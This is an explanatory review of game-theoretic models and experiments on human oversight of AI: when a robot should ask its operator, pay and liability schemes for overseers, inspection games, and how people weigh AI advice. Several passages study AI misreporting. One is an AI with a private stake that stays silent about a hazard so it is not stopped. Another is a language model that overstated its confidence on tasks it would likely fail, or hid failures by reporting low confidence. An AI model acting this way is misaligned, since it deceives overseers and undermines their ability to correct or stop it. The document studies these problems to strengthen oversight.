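The robot should ask about a hazardous rack if the chance that the operator would want to stop it is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how common hazards are. But an operator who ignores the meaning of questions will stop the robot only if she thinks at least 34% of racks are hazardous. If hazards rose from 30% to 35% of racks, she would be ready to stop the robot whenever it asked. The robot would then ask about the hazardous racks, and her average outcome would rise from 49 to about 245.

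Each side's behaviour makes sense given the other's. The robot doesn't ask because she would ignore the question, and she has no reason to treat questions as warnings if the robot doesn't use them that way. To escape, they have to change together. Since they share a goal, a designer could simply have the robot say that the bracket is broken, and the operator could believe it. (With conflicting interests, as an earlier section showed, she might not be able to.)

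A question also stops working as a warning if the robot asks too often. Suppose hazards affect only 5% of racks and the robot always asks about those. If it also asks about more than roughly 10% of sound racks, the chance of a hazard when it asks falls below 34%, and the operator goes back to ignoring its questions. A cautious designer who makes an AI ask about everything could therefore make its questions useless as warnings.

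### How repetition can help

Tong also studies repeated picks from the same rack. If the robot keeps working in silence, the operator learns from the results. In the example, a hazardous rack causes a fall or a dropped item on 90% of picks and a sound rack never does, so she will usually know after one accident.

An operator takes longer to become willing to intervene when each pick gives her weaker evidence. Tong shows that the average number of picks she needs lies between L/η and (L + M)/η. L is the distance in log-odds from her prior to the 34% threshold, η is the average information from one pick, and M is the furthest that one pick can move her towards the threshold. Suppose hazardous racks cause incidents on 20% of picks and sound ones on 10%, with the threshold unchanged. If the rack is hazardous, an operator who starts at 30% needs between 4 and 20 picks on average, and one who starts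 at 5% needs between 51 and 67.

The robot can shorten this by asking, although in this version of the model she ignores the question until the next pick. From then on, she stops the robot each time. If each pick counts for 90% as much as the one before, asking is better than never asking when the chance that she would want to stop the robot is above about 13%.

This assumes she already knows that the robot asks only about hazards. If she doesn't, she can learn it from experience. Suppose she oversees many different racks, 5% of them hazardous. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot's questions are warnings and a 90% chance that it asks just as often but at random. A question then implies a 14.5% chance of hazard, so she ignores it. If the load falls, she should raise the 10% to 69%, because an accident after a question is 20 times as likely if questions are warnings. She will then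 stop the robot the next time it asks. She needs only one accident to learn this, but that accident could be catastrophic.

### An AI that prefers not to be stopped

All of these results depend on the AI and the overseer sharing a goal. Suppose instead that the AI in the first example gets a private benefit B whenever its proposal goes ahead, on top of what the proposal is worth to the overseer. Acting is now worth 2.5 + B to the AI, and asking a perfect overseer is worth 7 + 0.7B. It still asks if B is below 15, which is the harm a bad proposal does. If the overseer errs 20% of the time, however, it asks only if B is below about 5.8. Her mistakes and the AI's bias both weaken its incentive to ask, so an AI with only a moderate bias may stop asking a careless overseer.

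A question from such an AI is still believable. The AI would rather act, and asking might get it stopped, so it has no reason to raise a false alarm. But its silence is less reassuring. In the warehouse, a robot with a private benefit above 740 would stay silent about the broken bracket even if the operator treated every question as a warning.

Overman and Bayati also consider an AI and an overseer whose goals differ. If each side's reward stays within κ of a common reward at every step, an AI that gains by acting instead of asking can leave the overseer worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40, not far below the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action. Small differences in goals can therefore make the guarantee almost useless over a long task. They also examine a case in which the overseer can correct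 the AI only by shutting it down. This case requires, among other conditions, that the proposal be worth at least as much to the overseer as to the AI, which rules out an AI that is keener to act than she is.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI that has no stake in the result, because it earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The AI knows its chance of success, reports high or low confidence, and aims to be hired again. The user doesn't know how honest or capable the AI is.

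Suppose a completed task is worth 10, doing it herself costs the user 4, and the fee is 1. She should delegate if the chance of success is above 70%. The AI has a 90% chance on easy tasks and a 40% chance on hard ones, and half of tasks are easy. In the last round, a dishonest AI reports high confidence every time, since it has no future reputation to protect. She should then delegate after a high-confidence report only if at least a third of AIs are honest. If fewer are, she does everything herself, including the easy tasks that the AI would probably have completed.

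Concern for its reputation doesn't make the AI report honestly in the earlier round. If the user expected honest reports, she would blame bad luck when the AI failed after a confident report, so the AI could overstate its confidence without harming its reputation for honesty. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in their two-round game. When they gave a language model the AI's role and told it its chances of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that this way of reporting eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation, and that most of that loss remains even if the user fully understands what the AI is doing, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

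The user learns how well the AI performs only when she delegates to it. An AI that expects to fail can therefore report low confidence so that she turns it down and never sees the failure. This can happen in the model only if she thinks most AIs are dishonest.

### Giving the overseer the choice to look

As one response, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes modifying an AI's goal so that it accepts shutdown whatever its other goals are, without having to be unsure of what people want. But accepting shutdown isn't enough in the warehouse example, where the operator has no reason to order it. Under this proposal, whether the AI keeps people informed enough to know when to stop it still depends on its original goal.

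Some definitions of a safely stoppable AI could discourage warnings. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that an AI neither block nor force its own shutdown. On a strict reading, an AI breaks the rule against forcing shutdown if it asks the operator because it knows the operator will stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the corresponding requirement because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the AI's actions would lead to catastrophe.

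The overseer can also use a gate, which takes away the AI's option to act without her. She can then stop any pick, but she gains no new information. The warehouse operator would still estimate +49 and approve the pick from the broken shelf. Because the robot has to request approval for every pick, she can't tell from a request that something may be wrong.

To replace the missing warning, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on whether the robot asks, such as a technician's inspection. If an inspection always reveals the state of the rack, her average outcome rises from 49 to 301, before subtracting the cost of inspecting. With a robot that reliably warns her, the average would be 271, because questions cost an average of 30 per pick. Inspecting every rack is therefore better than relying on a silent robot if each inspection costs less than 252, but better than relying on warnings only if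 it costs less than 30.

If hazards are rare, she won't want to inspect every rack. When 1% of racks are hazardous, an inspection saves her an average of 8.4 but costs 30. She could instead let something outside the robot's control choose which racks to inspect, such as a fixed list of risky actions, a random draw (discussed in the next section) or a separate monitor. Suppose a load sensor that the robot can't influence gives an alert for 80% of hazardous racks and 10% of sound ones. After an alert, the chance of a hazard is about 7.5%, and an inspection saves her an average of 63. She would then inspect about 11% of racks and catch 80% of the hazards, even if the robot never asked her anything.

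## Can pay, inspection or liability keep overseers checking?

In most of the earlier examples, the overseer herself bore the loss from a wrong decision. At work, her employer or the public usually bears most of it, so the employer has to give her a reason to check. But the employer often can't see how carefully she reads.

### Why a better AI makes checking more expensive

Suppose an AI makes an error in 5% of cases. The overseer can check a case, which takes effort she values at 1 unit of pay, and she corrects 80% of the errors in the cases she checks. Her employer pays her a bonus whenever the final result is correct. Checking raises the chance of a correct result by 0.8 × 5%, or 4 percentage points, so it is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least 25 units. If the AI errs in only 0.5% of cases, checking adds 0.4 points and the bonus must be at least 250. In general, the bonus must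 be at least 1.25/p, where p is the AI's error rate. The employer pays it in nearly every case, because nearly every result is correct whether or not she checks.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this the human–AI contracting paradox in 2025. In their model, the overseer is rational, the employer can't observe her effort, and her pay depends on the accuracy of the results. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that an employer may sensibly delay adopting a better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

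The last option sounds perverse, but the example can produce it. Suppose each uncorrected error costs the employer 1,000.

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed | Employer's cost per case, no checking | Employer's cost per case, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 15.6 | 80 | 31 |
| 5% | 25 | 50 | 35 |
| 4% | 31.3 | 40 | 39 |
| 3% | 41.7 | 30 | 47 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 5 | 251 |

An employer that pays for checking is worse off when the AI's error rate falls from 8% to 4%, because the bonus it pays for checking rises faster than its losses from errors fall. At 3%, the employer does better to stop paying for checks. Its costs then fall as the AI improves further, but nobody checks for the remaining errors.

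Wharton's summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If all the errors of the AI that errs 0.5% of the time fall in a known 5% of cases, it errs in 10% of those cases. The employer then needs a bonus of 12.5 in those cases only, averaging about 0.6 per case overall instead of 250.

Fines would also be cheaper than bonuses. If the overseer had to pay 25 for each error she let through, she would have the same incentive to check, and a wage of 1.25 per case would cover her effort and her expected fines. But the fine would have to rise to 250 for the better AI and 2,500 for an AI ten times better than that, and few employees could pay that much. Models of this problem therefore usually assume that pay can't be negative.

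### Paying for caught errors, including planted ones

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result and propose a solution. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Under more complicated rules, such as spot checks on a random sample, bonuses for overall accuracy or rewards for agreeing with other reviewers, the expected payment must still grow without limit, though possibly only in proportion to log(1/p) if the overseer is indifferent to risk.

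However, their proof requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. An employer that knows the AI's error rate can pay much less per case over a large batch. Suppose the overseer handles 10,000 cases from the AI with the 0.5% error rate. About 50 errors remain if she checks nothing, and about 10 if she checks everything. If she earns 1.1 per case, but only when at most 25 errors remain, she does best by checking about 80% of the cases. Her pay then averages about 1.05 per case instead of 250. The employer still has to find out how many errors remain, which could mean checking everything again. The method is also no use to a safety board that decides on a few releases a year.

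Yin and colleagues instead suggest that the employer replace the AI's output with a wrong one in a random share of cases, and pay a bonus each time the overseer corrects a planted error. If 5% of cases contain one, a bonus of 25 is enough to keep the overseer checking, however accurate the AI becomes. The employer pays the bonus in only 4% of cases, for an average of 1 per case, plus the cost of preparing the errors.

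Part of this saving comes from paying for errors caught instead of correct results, and an employer could also pay this way for real errors. With a 0.5% error rate, a reward of 250 for each error caught would again average 1 per case. The impossibility result doesn't cover this rule, because the payment depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on whether the final result is right. But the overseer would wait 250 cases on average for each reward, and she might demand extra pay for the risk. The employer would also have to work out which of her corrections were right. With planted errors, the employer already knows the answers and can pay smaller rewards more often.

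The scheme fails if the overseer can recognise planted errors before making any effort, because she then has no reason to check ordinary cases. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that the AI made in the past, which look like its other output. Partial recognition does less damage. In their simplest model, the overseer's effort on a case is proportional to the probability she assigns to its being planted. If she assigns an ordinary case 4% instead of 5%, her effort falls by a fifth.

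They tested the scheme on a task in which people correct an AI's labels so that a researcher can estimate a statistic. For the same precision, it cost about 80% less than the alternatives with data from a US election survey, and about 70% less with data on proteins. Although the data were real, the workers were simulated by a program that assumed they responded to the bonus, so the savings are not evidence about how people behave. The scheme still beat the alternatives in a variant where the simulated workers made only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort. Data-labelling companies have long used items with known answers to screen workers and set bonuses, although data labelling is an easier setting than safety review.

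An employer that plants hazards among the AI actions an overseer reviews would need a second barrier to stop any that she approves. It should also make sure that her checking is useful. In the running example from earlier sections, the check improves decisions only if more than about 1.2% of proposals are hazardous, but planted hazards could keep her checking long after real ones have become rarer than that.

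### Paying people to work independently

Pay for accuracy can also lead people to defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are. Suppose someone is right 90% of the time when she solves a problem herself, and the AI is right 80% of the time. She earns 10 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and she would give up 1.5 to avoid the effort of solving the problem. She expects 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 from solving it and 8 from accepting the AI's answer, so she defers.

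Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give the general rule. A rational person accepts the AI's answer if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β),

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of effort, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. In the example she defers to any AI that is right at least 75% of the time. A bonus of λ/P_H for each correct answer that she works out herself, or 1.67 here, would remove this distortion.

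One experiment tested bonuses for choosing correct labels oneself instead of accepting an AI's. Its 180 participants, all in the United States, had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. They saw the AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or chose one themselves. The first group earned 6 pence per correct answer. The second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had chosen the label themselves. The third earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 pence if they had chosen the label themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

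| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed how often people deferred, but it is doubtful that they improved accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain in the third group as statistically significant, but the gain is only 0.09 standard deviations, too small for an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 to distinguish from chance. The third group also worked more slowly. By a rough calculation, its members got about 15 images right in the time available, compared with about 16 in the group without a bonus.

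Some of the independent work was also for show, because participants could collect the bonus by declining the AI's label and then selecting the same one. They declined and then selected the same label in 17% of answers without a bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 45% with the bonus on every image. Some of these people may have reached the same answer honestly, but others wrote that they had done it for the money. Paying people for signs of independent judgment may therefore not make them judge independently.

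### Heavier penalties can mean less checking

The AI's errors so far have been accidents. Economists use inspection games to model deliberate violations. Suppose a developer can save 10 by cutting corners on safety tests. The overseer can inspect the tests at a cost of 1, and an inspection always reveals a violation. If she catches a violation, she loses only the cost of inspecting, and the developer pays a penalty of 20. If she misses one, she loses 20.

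If she always inspected, the developer would comply, and she would have no reason to inspect. If she never inspected, it would always cut corners, and she would want to inspect again. In equilibrium, each side must therefore be unpredictable, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent:

- The developer saves 10 from a violation and expects to pay 20 times the inspection rate. These are equal when she inspects 50% of the time.
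- The overseer loses 1 if she inspects, and 20 times the violation rate if she doesn't. These are equal when the developer violates 5% of the time.

If the penalty rises to 100 and the overseer still inspects half of the time, the developer would stop cutting corners. But the overseer would then inspect less, until the inspection rate fell to 10% and the developer was indifferent again. The higher penalty doesn't change the overseer's own payoffs, so the violation rate is still 5%.

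| Penalty | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Violations nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 4.95% |

The heavier penalty saves the overseer some inspections, but more violations go undetected. To reduce violations, somebody has to change her payoffs instead. The equilibrium violation rate would fall to 2.5% either if she earned 20 for each violation she caught or if an inspection cost half as much.

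The result depends on her deciding case by case whether an inspection is worthwhile. If she can commit to a random draw that selects 11% of cases, a developer facing a penalty of 100 expects to lose 11 and gain 10 from a violation, so it complies. She spends only 0.11 per case. Heavier penalties do help here, because with a penalty of 1,000 she would need to inspect little more than 1% of cases. But after a long run of clean inspections the draw will look like a waste of money, so it must be hard for her or her employer to cancel.

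Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to two AIs in training, a solver that may misbehave and an auditor that may check it. In their equilibrium, the solver behaves well with probability

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

With a reward of 20, an audit cost of 1 and no false alarms, this is 95%, the same as in the example above. The solver's own penalty affects only the audit rate. AIs in training may not settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards during training so that the solver stays well behaved and the auditor keeps a reason to audit.

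They tested this with two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could respond with a test that it predicted the program would fail. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well its earlier choices had worked. The share of problems the solver answered wrongly fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards, or with no auditor in training, that share ended at about 60%. On a separate benchmark of 400 problems, the solver answered 57% wrongly with changing rewards and 84% wrongly with one of the fixed schemes.

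The solver achieved part of this by declining to answer much more often, and on the separate benchmark it solved fewer problems overall than with that fixed scheme. Each method was trained only once. The main comparison was between changing and fixed rewards, so it doesn't directly test whether heavier penalties reduce auditing. The designer also chooses the reward for an auditor in training, while a human inspector's incentives depend partly on who employs her (a later section looks at who pays outside evaluators).

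### Who should be liable for harm?

Courts and legislators can also influence checking when they decide who must compensate the victims of an AI's mistakes. The EU extended its Product Liability Directive to software in 2024, but the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model an AI developer and a user who takes the final decision, like the overseer in earlier sections. The AI predicts whether a situation is good or bad, and the user can make an effort to find out whether a risky decision would pay off. If extra effort becomes more costly in proportion to the effort already made, her effort is proportional to

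her share of the liability × the AI's error rate as she sees it.

Her effort therefore halves if the AI's accuracy improves from 90% to 95%, if she believes it has, or if the developer takes on half of the liability. She makes no effort if the developer bears all of it. But she will also pay less for the AI when her share is larger, since she values it partly for shifting liability to someone else.

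If the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly, full user liability leads to the best levels of both user effort and AI accuracy. The developer invests in accuracy because it can charge her more for a better AI. If she overrates the AI, she makes too little effort, and the developer may invest too much or too little, depending on how her perception changes when the AI improves. Sharing liability can then help, in some cases by leading the developer to build a less accurate AI, which makes the user more careful.

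*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) instead assumes that users can't see how much the developer invests in accuracy. A developer that isn't liable then has no reason to invest, because it can't charge more for an improvement that users don't notice.

In one of their examples, an activity is worth 4 to the user. With probability 30% it harms other people, who lose 20, and the user loses 4 in reputation. She goes ahead only if the AI recommends it. The AI's advice is correct when the AI is "reliable" and no better than a coin toss otherwise. For 0.2, she can run a check that exposes 80% of unreliable advice. Their formulas give the following results, where net benefit is the combined gain of the user and developer after compensating the victims.

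| Reliability without investment | Who is liable | Does the user check? | Reliability after investment | Chance of harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | User | Yes | 50% | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | No | 63% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | User | Yes | 80% | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 89% | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 90% | User | No | 90% | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Developer | No | 98% | 0.25% | 2.60 |

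User liability is better for a mediocre AI because the user's checks are worth more than the developer's investment. The user stops checking once the AI is more than about 89% reliable, so the chance of harm rises from 0.6% to 1.5% as reliability improves from 80% to 90%. Above 89%, developer liability is better in every respect. At 80%, developer liability gives the higher net benefit but makes harm almost three times as likely, so a regulator that considers some harms impossible to compensate could reasonably prefer user liability.

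The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because De Chiara and colleagues also find that full user liability is best if everyone can see the AI's accuracy. Published test results that buyers can trust would therefore strengthen the case for making users liable.

Liability also affects whether people use AI at all. In the example, a liable user ignores an AI that is less than about 14% reliable. If the developer is liable instead, the user would follow favourable advice from even a very poor AI, so the developer of such an AI has to set a price that nobody will pay. But developer liability can reduce adoption when the user has much more reputation to lose. She knows she wouldn't check the advice if she weren't liable, so she may avoid the AI to protect her reputation.

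A compromise is to make the developer liable only if the user has checked. This leads to more checking, but not always to better decisions. Suppose a court can establish that the user ran the check but not what she found. In the example, with an AI that is 90% reliable, she would then run a check that she would otherwise skip. If the check showed that the advice was bad, she would go ahead with the activity anyway, because it is still worth 4 to her and would reduce her reputation by only 1.2 on average.

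### How not checking becomes normal

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI and accept the result unread. Unless she is exactly indifferent, she strictly prefers one option, so a small change in her circumstances can make her switch entirely from one to another.

In the paper's main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between a right and a wrong result is worth 14 to her, so she loses 1.4 on average by leaving a task to the AI, but saves the effort of doing it. If she isn't good enough at finding the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile, she does the task herself when it takes 1.3 units of effort and accepts the AI's result unread when it takes 1.5. In the second case she gains 0.1, while her employer, which has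 more at stake, loses about 2.2.

A more accurate AI can make her work less accurate. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, leaving the task to it costs her only 0.7. A worker whose effort is 1 then switches from doing the task herself to accepting the AI's result, and her accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. The model has only one worker, so it can't show a habit spreading between colleagues. But colleagues often use the same AI on the same terms, so one upgrade could lead everyone whose effort is between 0.7 and 1.4 to stop doing the task at the same time, even if nobody copies anyone else.

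People who overrate the AI stop checking sooner. In this example, a worker who believes the AI is as accurate as she is will give it any task that takes effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also concludes that whether a better AI improves joint results depends partly on how workers misjudge its ability.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's output. The AI's output alone matched them in 14. With the AI, the clinician's time per case fell by about a third. They calculate that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The difference between 17 and 15 cases could easily be chance, but the figures show the trade-off the model describes, less work for slightly worse results.

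Not checking can also become harder to reverse as skills fade. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn from cases in which the AI fails and forget when they don't practise. To keep their skill constant, they must work through at least this share of cases themselves:

γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If they learn ten times as fast as they forget, the share is 67% when the AI fails 5% of the time and 95% when it fails 0.5% of the time. A better AI gives them fewer failures to learn from, so they need more practice just as it becomes harder to justify. In the example from Huang and colleagues, a worker whose effort is 1.5 won't check at all unless, at full effort, she could find about 24% of the AI's errors. Someone whose skill has dropped below that level has no reason to start checking again, even if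 she used to be good at it. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible checking makes more workers check, provided the employer can observe real checking and not just the appearance of it.

Like a better AI, shared responsibility can give each overseer less reason to check. Agarwal and colleagues list free-riding among the problems of using several auditors. Suppose again that an AI errs in 5% of cases and that a check costs 1 and finds 80% of errors. An overseer who works alone and loses 50 from each missed error always checks, because checking reduces her expected loss by 2. Now suppose a second overseer with the same stake sees the same cases. If nothing determines which of them should check, and their checks miss errors independently, then in equilibrium each checks 62.5% of the time and 25% of errors get past both, compared with 20% for one overseer alone. With ten overseers, each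 checks only 9% of the time and 46% of errors get through. If the employer made one named person responsible for each case, the share of missed errors would return to 20%.

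## Do people seek and use advice as the models predict?

Most of the models assume that the overseer knows what advice is worth and combines it correctly with her own information. Experiments have tested this assumption mainly on students, online workers and quiz players, and less often on professionals such as radiologists.

### Asking when it is worth the price

In *Information foraging with an oracle* (Gordon, Chierichetti and colleagues, 2023), 58 students at an Italian university collected gems on a map. They could see where the gems were and a list of their values, but not which gem had which value. They could either take five gems, or ask an "oracle" to label them all and then take only three.

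Asking helps when a few gems are worth much more than the rest. Suppose nine gems are worth 1 and one is worth 10, and a player can either take two at random or ask which is best and take only that one. Asking earns 10, while taking two at random earns 3.8 on average. If all the gems were worth the same, asking would only waste a turn.

In the first of two studies, the researchers varied the values so that asking the oracle was the better choice on only some maps. Players refrained more than 90% of the time when asking was the worse choice, but they asked only 56% of the time when it was the better one, though more often if the advantage was large. Players who asked more also scored higher. Half of those who had failed to ask when they should have said they would do the same again. They saw their own score but not what they could have earned with the oracle's help, and an overseer who decides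 without advice can't make that comparison either.

Players almost never took a gem first and asked afterwards. Gordon and colleagues treat late questions as mistakes, but by their own mathematics it can be best to take a gem before deciding whether to ask. Suppose three gems are worth 1, one is worth 5, and a player has three turns, with a question using up one turn. Asking at once and never asking both earn 6 on average. Taking one gem and then asking only if it is worth 1 earns 6.25 on average. An overseer who runs her own check before deciding whether to consult an expert uses the same kind of strategy.

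In the second study, valuable gems lay close together, so players could find them by searching. On some maps, players who asked for advice could expect to earn about the same on average as if they hadn't asked, but with a more predictable score. Many players asked anyway, especially those who scored high on a questionnaire about intolerance of uncertainty. They may have been averse to risk in the ordinary sense, or they may have valued knowing for its own sake, a motive that the models in earlier sections leave out.

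People can also buy too much information. Gordon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants overpaid to learn the true average payoff of an unfamiliar gamble. In another experiment, however, people sensibly bought expert advice for the visual judgments they were least sure about.

### Checking less when the AI sounds sure

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied how advice changes people's own research. They asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, and could search the web before answering. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% were true.

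People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. Rational inattention predicts this, since a search is less likely to change the answer when the AI is certain.

As an earlier section explained, advice can't lower decision quality if the curve of quality against belief is convex. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated this curve from people's behaviour and found no significant departure from convexity. In a second round of the experiment, seeing the AI's probabilities raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, even though people put in about 10% less effort.

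In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none, according to an account quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky report that the more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40%. Better advice can therefore worsen decisions in practice as well as in theory, if it discourages enough effort.

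### Weighing advice against one's own view

Psychologists use judge–adviser experiments to measure how much weight people give to advice. A "judge" estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. A judge who starts at 100, sees 200 and ends at 130 has given the advice a weight of 30%. If the judge and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 50%. Judges usually give less than that, often around 30%.

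A judge who only underweights advice still gets most of its benefit. If the judge's expected squared error is 1 without advice, it is 0.5 with the best weight and 0.58 with a weight of 30%.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists did not benefit on average from seeing an AI's predictions. The experiment had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Some read each patient's X-ray under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

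The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to its own but didn't make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their error by 4%. The radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI, so they hadn't simply stopped examining the images. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

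The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. AI assistance improved radiologists' performance when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and worsened it when the AI's prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the performance of those who were already confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own even though they knew the AI had used the same X-ray. The second mistake is the correlation neglect described in an earlier section, and the first doesn't cancel it. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist and an AI each estimate a 40% probability based only on the same shadow. The radiologist should stay at 40%, but if she treats the AI's evidence as independent,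 she will raise her estimate to 51% even if she gives that evidence only a quarter of its full weight.

The researchers prove that underweighting the AI can't make its advice harmful if the person weighs her own evidence correctly, but that the advice can be harmful if she overlooks the overlap between the AI's information and her own. They conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

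### Distrust of the AI or trust in oneself?

The fact-checkers also gave the AI too little influence, but mainly because they overweighted their own evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky compare the weights each group gave to the AI and to their own evidence, where 1 is the correct weight for each. An earlier analysis of the radiology data found that radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence 0.87. The fact-checkers' weights were 0.8 and 1.6. The table applies these weights to a case where the two sources are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

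| Own estimate | AI's estimate | Correct conclusion | Radiologists | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 83% | 97% |

The radiologists and the fact-checkers both stay too close to their own view when the AI disagrees. When it agrees, the radiologists are too cautious and the fact-checkers are too confident. Of the statements that fact-checkers called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points.

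Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, a record of the AI's past accuracy might help professionals, while amateurs need a record of their own mistakes.

### When to leave the case to the AI

The second round of the fact-checking experiment compared several ways of dividing the work. In the last two rows of the table, the AI decides the cases where it is confident.

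| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% |

People were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure. When it gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Once the AI decided those cases itself, showing people its probability for the others made no significant difference.

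Because GPT-4o is now well out of date, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. Working alone with web access, the model was right 86.4% of the time. The best division of work between people and the AI would raise this only to 86.7%, while letting people make every decision with its help would lower it to 83.0%. The AI's true accuracy is probably higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

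These results depend on the AI giving calibrated probabilities and having no stake in the answer. An overseer can't assume that when the AI is assessing its own proposal. The results also treat both kinds of error as equally bad. The overseer in the running example wants to block any proposal with more than a 9.1% chance of being hazardous, so she couldn't let an AI approve everything it considered 69% likely to be safe.

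### Knowing when to hand over

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied delegation and advice in the same teams. In 24 quiz matches, 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. They made 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

In one part of each match, an AI could interrupt a question to answer for its team, and the team couldn't overrule it. After a wrong answer, the team could lose points and couldn't try again. The players could "mute" an AI for the rest of the match, taking back the power they had delegated. One team muted its AI right after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

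Eight of the nine teams gained from muting the AI, and on average the teams got 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. But they chose the best moment only 9% of the time. They muted too late in 73% of cases, often after the AI had already lost them points, and too early in 18%, by an average of about ten questions in a twenty-question match. An overseer who learns from an AI's failures in the same way may also withdraw its authority only after it has caused harm.

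In the other part, the team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AIs, and then made a final choice. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final ones 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. The players missed 3.9% of the opportunities to correct a wrong answer with the AIs' help, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time.

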